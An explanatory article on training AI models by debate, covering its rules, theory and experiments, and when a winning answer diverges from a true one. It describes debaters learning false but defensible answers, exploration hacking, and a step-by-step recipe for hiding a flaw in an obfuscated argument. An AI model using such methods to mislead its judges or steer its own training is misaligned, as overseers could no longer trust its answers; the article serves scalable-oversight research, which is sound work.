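# Defensible versus true answers in AI debate training

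## How does training by debate work?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two copies of a model argue about a question, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later work on debate either builds on their version or tries to fix its problems.

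### The problem

Developers train many of a model's skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A few lines of code can score a maths problem with a known answer or a program that comes with tests, but much useful work can't be checked this way.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what the human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them by watching. In a third group, any flaws in the answer are too subtle for a person to notice, even when they can see the whole answer.

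*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an expert would struggle to score a paper by an AI agent that had carried out an entire study in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices along the way, and several options look plausible at each one. It may also have computed statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then written up the most surprising, which would make the finding close to worthless even though nobody thought to forbid this in the instructions.

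A model learns to produce whatever earns a high score, so a mistaken score does lasting damage. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from a Google DeepMind team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that it is often easier to talk a judge into a high score than to do the task properly. The general problem is called scalable oversight, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as how to give accurate feedback to a system when the human judges have limited skill and time. Debate is one proposed solution. A second AI, as capable as the first, looks for flaws in the first one's answer, and the human judge has the smaller job of deciding which AI argued better, much as a jury does when it hears opposing expert witnesses.

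### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

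Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, developers can stop after step 2 and use the opening answer without a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. The first debater, usually called Alice in the literature, says Alaska. Nobody can tell from that answer alone whether somewhere better exists. The second debater, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would probably give Bob the win. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge leans back towards Bali. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind.

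The judge's opinion partway through the debate was very unreliable. The judge favoured Bali because one fact was missing, then Alaska because another was. So the debate ends when neither debater has anything left to say, regardless of how sure the judge feels.

The debaters also leave out most of what a travel agent would mention, such as the beaches, the weather in February, or that Hawaii is warm and Americans don't need a passport to go there. If Alice had responded to Bali with "wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to the answer she first gave. Irving and colleagues concede that this would be an odd way for two people to talk. They care about how debaters behave after long training, when they already know their best arguments and don't need to discover them mid-debate.

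Every possible point about the vacation, along with all the replies and counter-replies, forms an enormous tree. Making and judging every argument in the tree would be the fully expanded debate, which is only hypothetical. The real reason one destination is better than another lies in the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path can stand in for the rest because each debater chose their arguments to beat the other. Bob could have attacked Alaska in any way and picked the attack most likely to work, so if it fails, weaker attacks would presumably have failed too. This inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob overlooked a strong objection, Alice's win is no evidence that the objection was unsound.

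Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go cannot tell whether an opening move is good, because that depends on every possible continuation. But the beginner can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

Irving and colleagues also give an example from arithmetic, counting primes, in which the narrowing is exact. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,000. The correct answer is 168, but the first debater claims 170. The rules also require it to give a figure for the lower half of the range. It correctly says there are 95 primes below 500, which commits it to 75 in the upper half, where there are really 73. The second debater points to the upper half, and the first must then split that range in the same way. After about ten splits, the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. If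 the first debater had told the truth throughout, the second would never have found a false half to point to. The number of splits grows slowly with the limit, so a limit a hundred binary digits long would need only about a hundred.

According to the theorem behind the example, a judge who can only do quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a proposed solution is thought to be limited to a much smaller class, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge without human failings.

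### Two forms, and who picks the side

In the vacation debate, both debaters offer an answer and the judge decides between them. Several recent training experiments use another form, in which only the first debater answers and the second criticises that answer. The judge then accepts or rejects it. The debaters' names vary with the form. The first may be called the proposer, prover or generator, and the second the critic, estimator or responder.

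In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the critic form of debate on competition-style mathematics. The first debater writes a solution, and the second reads it and writes a short critique. In a longer variant, the first debater also gets a rebuttal. A weaker model then judges whether the final answer is correct, voting eight times to reduce noise, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes go to the first debater, it gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25.

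The two forms of debate reward somewhat different things. When both debaters propose answers, a poor answer can win if the other is worse. When one debater answers and the other attacks that answer, the outcome depends on whether the judge can be persuaded to reject it.

In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues counted this as a safety advantage, because the training never deliberately rewards a model for fooling a person. The critic form lets only the first debater choose its answer. The second is rewarded when the judge rejects that answer, even if it is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real errors, but a critic that confirmed a correct solution would have given up its reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept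 this incentive. They compare the second debater to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they are concerned only with whether the first debater's opening answer is honest.

Many experiments assign sides to the debaters instead of letting them choose. Irving and colleagues did this in their first test, where they made one player honest and the other a liar. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two language models a story and a question with two possible answers, and assigned one answer to each model. The judge could not see the story. Assigning sides guarantees that exactly one debater defends the correct answer, so the researchers can count how often the judge picks it.

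When debaters are assigned their answers, the debate does not show which answer a model would have chosen itself, and a trained model will choose its own. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other opposes it. The paper compared this with a lone AI that chose its own answer and argued for it unopposed. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at catching wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. The models were not trained on the judge's verdicts.

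### How the debaters learn

Developers train models to debate through self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the results of both. Programs that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess learned this way. Because the opponent improves as fast as the player, the game never becomes too easy. Self-play also keeps the two sides roughly matched; otherwise, a much stronger first debater might tell lies that its opponent could not expose.

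Self-play is supposed to approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own. The hope is that at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe one way it could cycle instead. Both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to spot lies because there are none left to spot, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

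In the original version of debate, the judge is a person. But people are slow and training needs a very large number of verdicts, so Irving and colleagues already expected a model trained on human judgments to decide most debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for a person to read in time. Experiments therefore usually use a frozen judge, a weaker model that does not change while the debaters learn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, for example, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. This setup is meant to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of its successor. Because the judge does not change, it remains prone to the same mistakes throughout training.

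### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Training by debate rests on one claim from Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Refuting a lie means giving an argument that shows the judge it is wrong. If this is easier than lying successfully, a debater that lies will tend to lose, and self-play will train it not to lie.

The intuition behind debate is that a lie has to be consistent with the facts around it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the method, describes a game in which two people see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and one of them must lie about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar says that the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest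 player replies that there should then be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the liar has to invent another explanation. Staff who played the game informally found that the honest player tended to win.

Irving and colleagues said the claim is empirical and might hold in some settings but not others. They first tested it on images of handwritten digits, using a small classifier as a judge that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each declared which digit they would argue for, then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

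Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same tendency in debates held in language. Non-expert human judges chose correctly 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time when they also read a debate. Model judges chose correctly 48% and 76% of the time, respectively. Debaters assigned the correct answer were more persuasive, and their advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled.

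Both experiments, though, gave the honest debater evidence that judges could trust. Debaters could not fake pixels, and in the reading task a tool marked which quotations really came from the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave judges no such help. Its debaters argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a real gain, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

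Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss a case. In panels of identical judges, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. The founding claim therefore seems true for some judges and some questions, but nobody has shown that it is true in general.

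### What the reward depends on

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write out the training loop as a formal protocol. In each round a question arrives, the first debater proposes an answer, the two sides argue, and the debaters receive the verdict. Most importantly, the protocol then records the correct answer but does not reveal it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues worked under the same restriction. They had the correct answers to all their maths problems, but in debate training they used them only to measure how well the training was working.

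Debate training deliberately bases the reward on the judge's verdict because it is meant for questions whose correct answers nobody has. Anyone who had the correct answers could reward the model for matching them, without a debate. The judge may be instructed to choose the true answer, but only the judge's decision affects the reward. The first debater therefore gets the same reward for a false answer that survives the second debater's attack as for a true one, and the same penalty for a true answer that the judge rejects as for a false one.

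Training of this kind teaches a model to give answers that win. When are those the true ones?

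## What does a first debater trained to win learn to answer?

It learns to give whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept after the second debater has attacked it. Call that probability the answer's defensibility:

D(a) = the probability that the judge accepts answer *a* after the second debater has argued against it

The probability averages over everything that can differ between debates: which objection the second debater raises, how well the first debater replies, and how the judge votes. The share of judge votes that Kenton and colleagues used as a reward is a rough estimate of D. Because D depends on the opponent as well as the judge, the same answer can be highly defensible against one opponent and barely defensible against another.

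It helps to keep four questions about an answer apart:

- Is it true?
- Would it persuade the judge if nobody objected?
- Would it survive a perfect opponent, one that finds a refutation whenever one exists?
- Would it survive the opponent that training actually produced?

Ordinary training with an AI judge rewards a model for persuading the judge when no one argues back. When Kenton and colleagues trained a first debater alone in this way, its reward kept climbing while its share of correct answers fell. Debate training rewards the first debater for persuading the judge despite the trained opponent's arguments. Most of the theory behind debate concerns a perfect opponent, so it applies to a real training run only as far as the trained opponent resembles a perfect one.

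### A worked example

Take a question with one true answer and one tempting false one. All the numbers here are invented. When the first debater gives the true answer, it wins 70% of debates; in the other 30%, the second debater comes up with an objection that sounds good enough. The false answer has a flaw. If the second debater misses it, the judge accepts the answer 95% of the time. If the second debater finds it, the judge accepts the answer only 5% of the time. Let q be the probability that the second debater finds the flaw. Then

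D(false) = 0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.95 − 0.9q

The false answer matches the true answer's 0.70 when q is 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. When q is lower, the false answer earns more reward on average, and training pushes the first debater towards it.

| Who attacks the answer | Judge accepts the true answer | Judge accepts the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85% | 95% |
| An opponent that finds the flaw one time in five | 70% | 77% |
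| An opponent that finds the flaw half the time | 70% | 50% |
| A perfect opponent | 70% | 5% |

Debate can reward true answers even when the opponent is far from perfect, since catching the flaw in a false answer three times in ten is enough to make the true answer earn more reward on average. But the threshold is sharp. If the opponent finds the flaw only one time in five, the false answer earns more on average, so with enough training the first debater should end up giving it nearly every time rather than mixing true and false answers.

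The discovery probability also depends on both the question and the opponent. An opponent might catch nine in ten arithmetic slips but only one in ten misdescribed sources. A first debater trained against it would learn to do its arithmetic correctly but be careless about its sources.

More generally, write t for the true answer's win rate, m for the false answer's win rate when the opponent misses the flaw, and f for its win rate when the opponent finds it. Training favours the true answer when

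q > (m − t) / (m − f)

If spurious objections lower the true answer's win rate from 70% to 50%, the opponent has to find the flaw in a false answer half the time instead of 28% of the time. The opponent also has to find it half the time if the true answer still wins 70% of debates but the judge accepts the false answer in 45% of debates after hearing the refutation. If the judge does so in more than 70% of debates, even an opponent that always finds the flaw isn't good enough, because the refuted false answer wins more often than the true one.

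A stronger attacker finds more real flaws, but it may also get better at making true answers look bad. In early runs without word limits on critiques, Kenton and colleagues saw the second debater write longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem. When that happens, the first debater gets close to zero reward for true and false answers alike, so it learns almost nothing about which to give.

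In the experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings on programming-contest problems and abstract puzzles, and gave no benefit in the other two. Where it helped, it raised the judge's macro-F1, a score for how well the judge recognises both right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The critic helped only when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who had read just the first debater's opening. The judge also had to treat the critic's verdict as a claim to check, and the advantage was lost if it merely summarised what the critic had said.

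### When the winning answer is the true one

The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues describes a case in which the most defensible answer is always the true one. The proof builds up one turn at a time. Let H be the judge, a quick procedure that reads what is in front of it and answers yes or no. With no debaters, H can settle only the questions it can work out alone. With one debater making a single statement x, the correct answer is yes if

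there is an x such that H(question, x) = yes

This covers problems with solutions that are quick to check. Adding an opponent who replies with y gives

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes

In other words, the first debater has an opening that no reply can beat. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and when the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the formulas cover all of PSPACE. Requiring the opening to win "for every y" amounts to assuming a perfect opponent, because y ranges over all possible replies, including ones that a trained model would never think of.

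Suppose that in the prime-counting debate, the second debater challenges the false claim that the upper half contains 75 primes. There are really 37 primes from 500 to 749 and 36 from 750 to 999, so the first debater might claim 37 and 38. The second debater challenges the 38. The first could spread the error by claiming 19 primes in each half of that range, when each has 18. The second can then challenge either half. After a few more splits, the first debater is defending the claim that a single number, perhaps 961, is prime. The judge tests it, finds that it equals 31 × 31, and gives the win to the second debater.

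Suppose the first debater now faces a weaker opponent that can only guess which half is false. The first debater claims 169 and hides the one extra prime in a single half at every split. Each guess has a one-half chance of picking the false half, and there are ten splits, so the opponent exposes the lie about once in 1,024 debates. Any wrong guess moves the debate to a true claim, which the first debater can defend honestly to the end. Against this opponent, the false answer has a defensibility above 99.9%, even though the rules and the judge have not changed.

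A true answer can also lose if the debater can't support it. Suppose the first debater correctly answers from memory that there are 168 primes below 1,000, but has never counted how many fall in each half of that range. If it guesses 96 below 500 and 72 above, a competent opponent will challenge one of those figures and win.

So the theorem needs four things:

1. The judge is right at the last step.
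2. The second debater finds any refutation that exists.
3. The first debater can defend the true answer wherever the opponent chooses to attack.
4. Both debaters play at, or near, equilibrium.

The judge's task in the prime debate is trivial, but it may not be with human judges. A judge who wrongly insisted that 961 was prime would award the win to the debater who lied.

Li and colleagues emphasize how much the original theorem demands of the second debater, which has to work out for itself which of the first debater's claims is false. This may take far more computation than making the claims did. The theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, but real ones don't, so a false answer may survive because neither debater can find the flaw. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a newer theory in which the number of queries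 the judge must make grows only logarithmically, but it also assumes unlimited debaters and lists what happens with limited ones as an open problem.

As for defending the truth, some true answers may have no argument that a judge could follow, however capable the debater.

### Two gaps between a debate and the truth

Outside mathematics nobody can test the whole chain from debate to truth at once, because that would take the correct answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore go by way of the fully expanded debate, which they call M and in which a judge rules at the end of every branch. It lets them split the claim that a debate-trained model answers truthfully into two smaller claims:

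- At equilibrium, the model gives the same answers as M, or as a slightly perturbed version of M.
- For most tasks, those answers of M are true.

The two claims fail for different reasons. The first fails if the debaters choose the wrong path through the tree. In the worked example, the opponent finds the flaw only one time in five, so most debates don't reach the refutation, even though the full tree contains it. Developers can address this with a stronger opponent, more computation or better rules.

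None of that helps if M itself is wrong. Buhl and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. People and models know some things only from long experience, such as which research project is likely to succeed, and can't turn that knowledge into a step-by-step argument. Conversely, a false conclusion can rest on a word that means one thing in one branch of the argument and something else in another. If judges look only at the ends of branches, each end will seem fine, and no judge will notice the change in meaning.

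The judges at the ends of debates may also be mistaken. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over training, but not systematic ones, such as a bias that most people share. When a model replaces human judges, both the model's departures from human judgment and human judgment's departures from the truth need to be bounded.

The phrase "slightly perturbed" matters because training only gets close to equilibrium, so at best it reproduces M with small errors. Those errors must not change the conclusion. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that rests on a majority of published papers. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, misreading a few doesn't change the conclusion, but if only 50 do, misreading one can. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that most arguments can tolerate such errors, but they leave the box for this evidence blank in their diagram of the safety argument.

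Most theoretical work on debate rules aims to make debates agree with the full tree. Whether the full tree agrees with the truth depends mainly on human input, and Buhl and colleagues expect getting good input to be among the hardest parts of their argument.

### Debates that are too short

Even perfect debaters can have an incentive to give a false answer if the judge hears too little of the debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, evaluate a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play produces only correct answers, and study when this happens in a deliberately simple game.

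The world in this game is an endless list of numbers, hidden from the judge but known to both debaters. The question asks for some quantity that depends on those numbers. The debaters state their answers, then take turns revealing one number at a time until each has revealed N. They can't lie about the numbers. The judge makes its best estimate from what it has seen, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

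If the question depends on N numbers or fewer, either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. The judge then learns the truth, so the true answer is the best one to give. If the question depends on N + 1 numbers, this is no longer guaranteed, and the error can be as large as the scale allows.

In one of their examples, each hidden number is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the debaters must say whether the first N + 1 numbers contain an odd number of ones, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge's estimate stays at one half until the judge has seen all N + 1, because a single unseen number is as likely to change the result as not. The debater with the true answer can reveal only N of the numbers, and the opponent reveals irrelevant numbers. The best answer to give is therefore one half, which is always wrong because the true answer is 0 or 1. Both debaters know the true answer, even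 though one half looks like an admission of uncertainty.

If the judge instead expects most of the numbers to be 0, its belief swings confidently from one side to the other each time a debater reveals a 1. Other questions let a debater stall by revealing an unlikely problem with the opponent's case. The opponent then has to use one or more turns to reveal the equally unlikely fact that removes it, and after enough of these exchanges the judge runs out of patience. In lopsided questions, a claim is true only if many separate things hold. The honest debater has to show each one, while the liar only has to avoid mentioning them.

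The judge in this game treats the revealed numbers as if the debaters had picked them without a motive. A shrewder judge might learn something from what the debaters avoid revealing. Still, the game gives a test that doesn't require correct answers, which is to swap the debaters' speaking order and see how much the result changes. In the game, the error is always at least half the gap between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate in which speaking order matters a lot is probably far from truth-promoting.

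The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues fits this. In debates over six pixels, when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 87.4% of games moving first and 90.4% moving second, a gap of three points. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 67.4% and 81.5%, a gap of 14 points. With four pixels, removing the commitment widened the gap from three points to 17 and cut the honest player's average win rate from 85.2% to 59.7%. Like the splitting rule in the prime debate, making a debater commit to its answer seems to help because the liar can't change its story to suit the last thing the opponent revealed.

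A small gap is much weaker evidence than a large one, though. In the odd-or-even question with equal chances, the judge's estimate is one half whoever speaks last, so reversing the order produces no gap even though the answer is wrong.

### Which equilibrium?

A game may have several equilibria, some honest and some not, and developers can't choose which one training reaches. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a set of debate rules as successful only if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium. Accuracy is averaged over the training questions, so the model may still be wrong on any particular one.

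Their own guarantee uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and chooses the best reply. Here the first debater commits. For any dishonest strategy it adopts, the second debater has a reply that wins on average. But the right reply depends on the strategy, so the second debater has to keep adjusting as the first one learns.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for the same class of problems. Under their rules, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. They argue that this makes training much more stable. The result also holds for each question separately, not only on average.

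Honesty can be the dominant strategy and still have only a small advantage. Under these rules, the first debater breaks its answer into sub-claims, and the second picks one to pursue at random, with odds based on the structure of the argument. They repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. An honest first debater always wins. A dishonest one loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a lie could lose only one debate in 64, making it about 98% defensible, while the truth is 100% defensible. Training would still favour the truth, but noise could easily hide the difference. Running the debate many times and rejecting any answer that loses even once fixes this. The same lie would survive 200 debates only about 4% of the time.

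### Getting there by training

Training will only ever bring debaters close to equilibrium, so a theorem about equilibrium doesn't settle how trained debaters will behave. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge, and they admitted that this hope is "far from a solid argument". They thought a lot depends on the judge's instructions, particularly how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

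Buhl and colleagues break the claim that training has reached equilibrium into three parts. There must be an equilibrium that models with realistic computing power can play. Training must have settled, which developers can judge by whether rewards have stopped improving. And it must have settled at an equilibrium of the whole game. Two debaters can get stuck at a point where no small change helps either of them because neither has ever tried a certain kind of objection.

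Of the possible causes, Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them. As a check, they suggest freezing the first debater, continuing to train the second, and seeing whether the first debater's reward drops. If the reward hardly changes, the first debater was probably playing as well as it could. If it drops a lot, the discovery probability in training was lower than it could have been, and some of the first debater's winning answers may have been false. They have other ideas too, but they say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee of this kind.

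Training may also never settle. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies, and the worked example shows why. Suppose the first debater gives the false answer in half of all debates. If the second debater gets better at finding the flaw, so that q rises by 0.1, its overall win rate goes up by 4.5 percentage points. If the first debater gives the false answer in only one debate in a hundred, the same improvement adds less than a tenth of a point. The second debater therefore has less incentive to stay good at finding flaws as the first becomes more honest. If the second debater's skill then decays until q is below 0.28, the false answer starts to win again and keeps winning until the second debater relearns the skill.

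If a developer happened to stop training during the dishonest phase, the first debater would be dishonest, and the developer might have trouble noticing without an answer key.

One remedy is to make the current debaters play against copies saved earlier in training, so that they keep facing old lies. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, trained against a pool of past opponents. Its successors did without one, which is some evidence that cycles aren't inevitable, though Go, unlike debate, has fixed rules for deciding the winner. Irving and colleagues also propose letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would help less with errors the first debater doesn't know it is making.

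### Clinging to a lost argument

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued that a debater who has lost on the merits still has nothing to lose by carrying on, and that this could undermine honesty even at equilibrium, when the debaters are as good as they can be. The essay tries to justify debate without assuming factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones.

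Demski assumes that every bad argument has a refutation that a person would accept. But good arguments may also have replies that merely sound like refutations. If so, a debater facing certain defeat can always find another reply, the judge's opinion flips back and forth, and whoever speaks last wins. That debater does better to keep replying, because an even chance of speaking last is better than a certain loss.

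Demski proposed changing the scoring to fix this. The judge would rate each statement as it was made. A reply that seemed to defeat the previous statement would earn one point, the debater it defeated would lose two, and conceding would leave the score unchanged. If the penalty were only one point, a dishonest reply would gain a point immediately and lose it only if the opponent got to answer. If the debate has a probability p > 0 of ending first, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is positive, so lying would score better on average than conceding. With a two-point penalty, the expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p), which is negative whenever the debate is more likely than not to continue.

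Rohin Shah, who later worked on the training experiment of Kenton and colleagues, disagreed in the comments under the essay. Shah argued that a losing debater may want to go on, but that doesn't mean it will win. If some honest arguments have no convincing reply, an honest debater will eventually make such an argument, and honesty is the only equilibrium as long as the debate is long enough for that to happen. In a debate with turns, the debater that keeps arguing a losing case is also the second one, facing an honest first debater, so developers can still use the first debater's answer.

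Shah also pointed out that the new scoring could backfire. If the first debater lies, the second can earn a point by refuting the lie, but then loses two if the first gives a convincing-sounding reply. Refuting is worthwhile only if that happens less than half the time. Otherwise the second debater does better by staying silent, and the lie goes unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and withdrew the claim that the new scoring was better.

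Demski still thought that honesty under ordinary scoring would be a weak equilibrium. If there is always a plausible reply, the second debater loses nothing by lying where it should concede, and the smallest imperfection in the first debater's play makes lying the better strategy. Shah accepted that the more often honest claims have dishonest replies, the weaker the equilibrium. If every honest argument has a dishonest reply, Shah argued, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish it from dishonesty.

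They also disagreed about the rules. Shah's proof that an honest first debater wins assumes that the second debater must attack some part of the first one's argument. Demski imagined a first debater who answers that 2 + 2 is 4, and an opponent who ignores the reasoning and argues instead that 2 + 3 is 6, and 2 is one less than 3, so 2 + 2 must be 5. If challenged on 2 + 3, the opponent can offer another sum with the same mistake, and keep doing this until the debate ends. The prime-counting rules prevent this because the second debater can only challenge one of the first debater's figures. Shah preferred such rules and added that a judge could, if necessary, follow both arguments in parallel with twice the work.

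Debates of this kind would at least be detectable. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If that opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

Demski came to think that a clever enough adversary could probably find a convincing reply to any claim, true or false, and that true and false claims differ in how hard those replies are to find. In that case the equilibrium might not be honest, and the argument for debate has to be about training. A model might stay honest because lying badly would lose it points, so it would have to acquire all the skills for misleading the judge well at once. Shah agreed that one could argue this way. But the argument depends on how hard models find it to mislead a judge during training, and Demski doubted that anyone could easily become confident about that. Spelling out the argument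 left Demski with somewhat less faith in debate.

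## What if a false answer has a flaw that nobody can find?

The outcome of the worked example depended on q, the probability that the second debater finds the flaw in a false answer. Developers can raise q by making the second debater a better critic, but only if a better critic could find the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there must be a mistake but neither can find it, so q stays close to zero as long as they have similar abilities, as they do in self-play.

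### The physics debates

The problem was discovered in debates between people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates about physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had to be careful readers who were weak at physics, so they qualified only if they answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

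Dishonest debaters could dodge precise questions, or make a vague statement early on and later give it whatever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop both tricks. To prevent dodging, debaters had to set out explicit subquestions with answers, and the debate then moved into one of these. To prevent shifts in meaning, an opponent could cross-examine a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement, which doesn't know where the debate went next. Nobody can copy a human debater, so in one version of the rules a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

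One tactic still worked after all of these changes. A dishonest debater could break the argument for a wrong answer into many plausible subclaims, with a fatal error somewhere among them that the honest debater couldn't locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The first few times the argument was split in two, neither half looked more suspect than the other. They knew no easier way to find the mistake than to go through every claim.

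The honest arguments were no simpler. In some written out for comparison, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches, where the widest gap in their confidence was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

This evidence comes from one research team and a small group of debaters. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

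### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building these arguments.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would claim, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it would help your case if it were false.
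3. Argue that the subclaim is true, and that it implies your answer.
4. Do the same for each of the claims you have just made.

In formal logic the method works exactly. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. The first debater claims A, and also claims that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Both debaters can follow this reasoning, but neither knows which claim to attack.

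The first debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more coin-flip statements, B and C. That makes four claims, and again exactly one is false:

| If A is | and | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

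The four cases are equally likely. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and the second debater can say only that each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. The first debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so the second debater can't learn it from the first.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. A debater can know that the answer is yes without knowing the factors, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without factoring it.

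In the example by Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater reports the result of a primality test and gives a two-part proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that a "not prime" result is always correct. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors, and also argues in two parts. It picks a number X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X.

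The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't reliably say which. If it could, it could find a factor by asking itself the same question about smaller and smaller ranges, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers like this one. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof, saying that one of its two parts must be wrong but that it isn't sure which.

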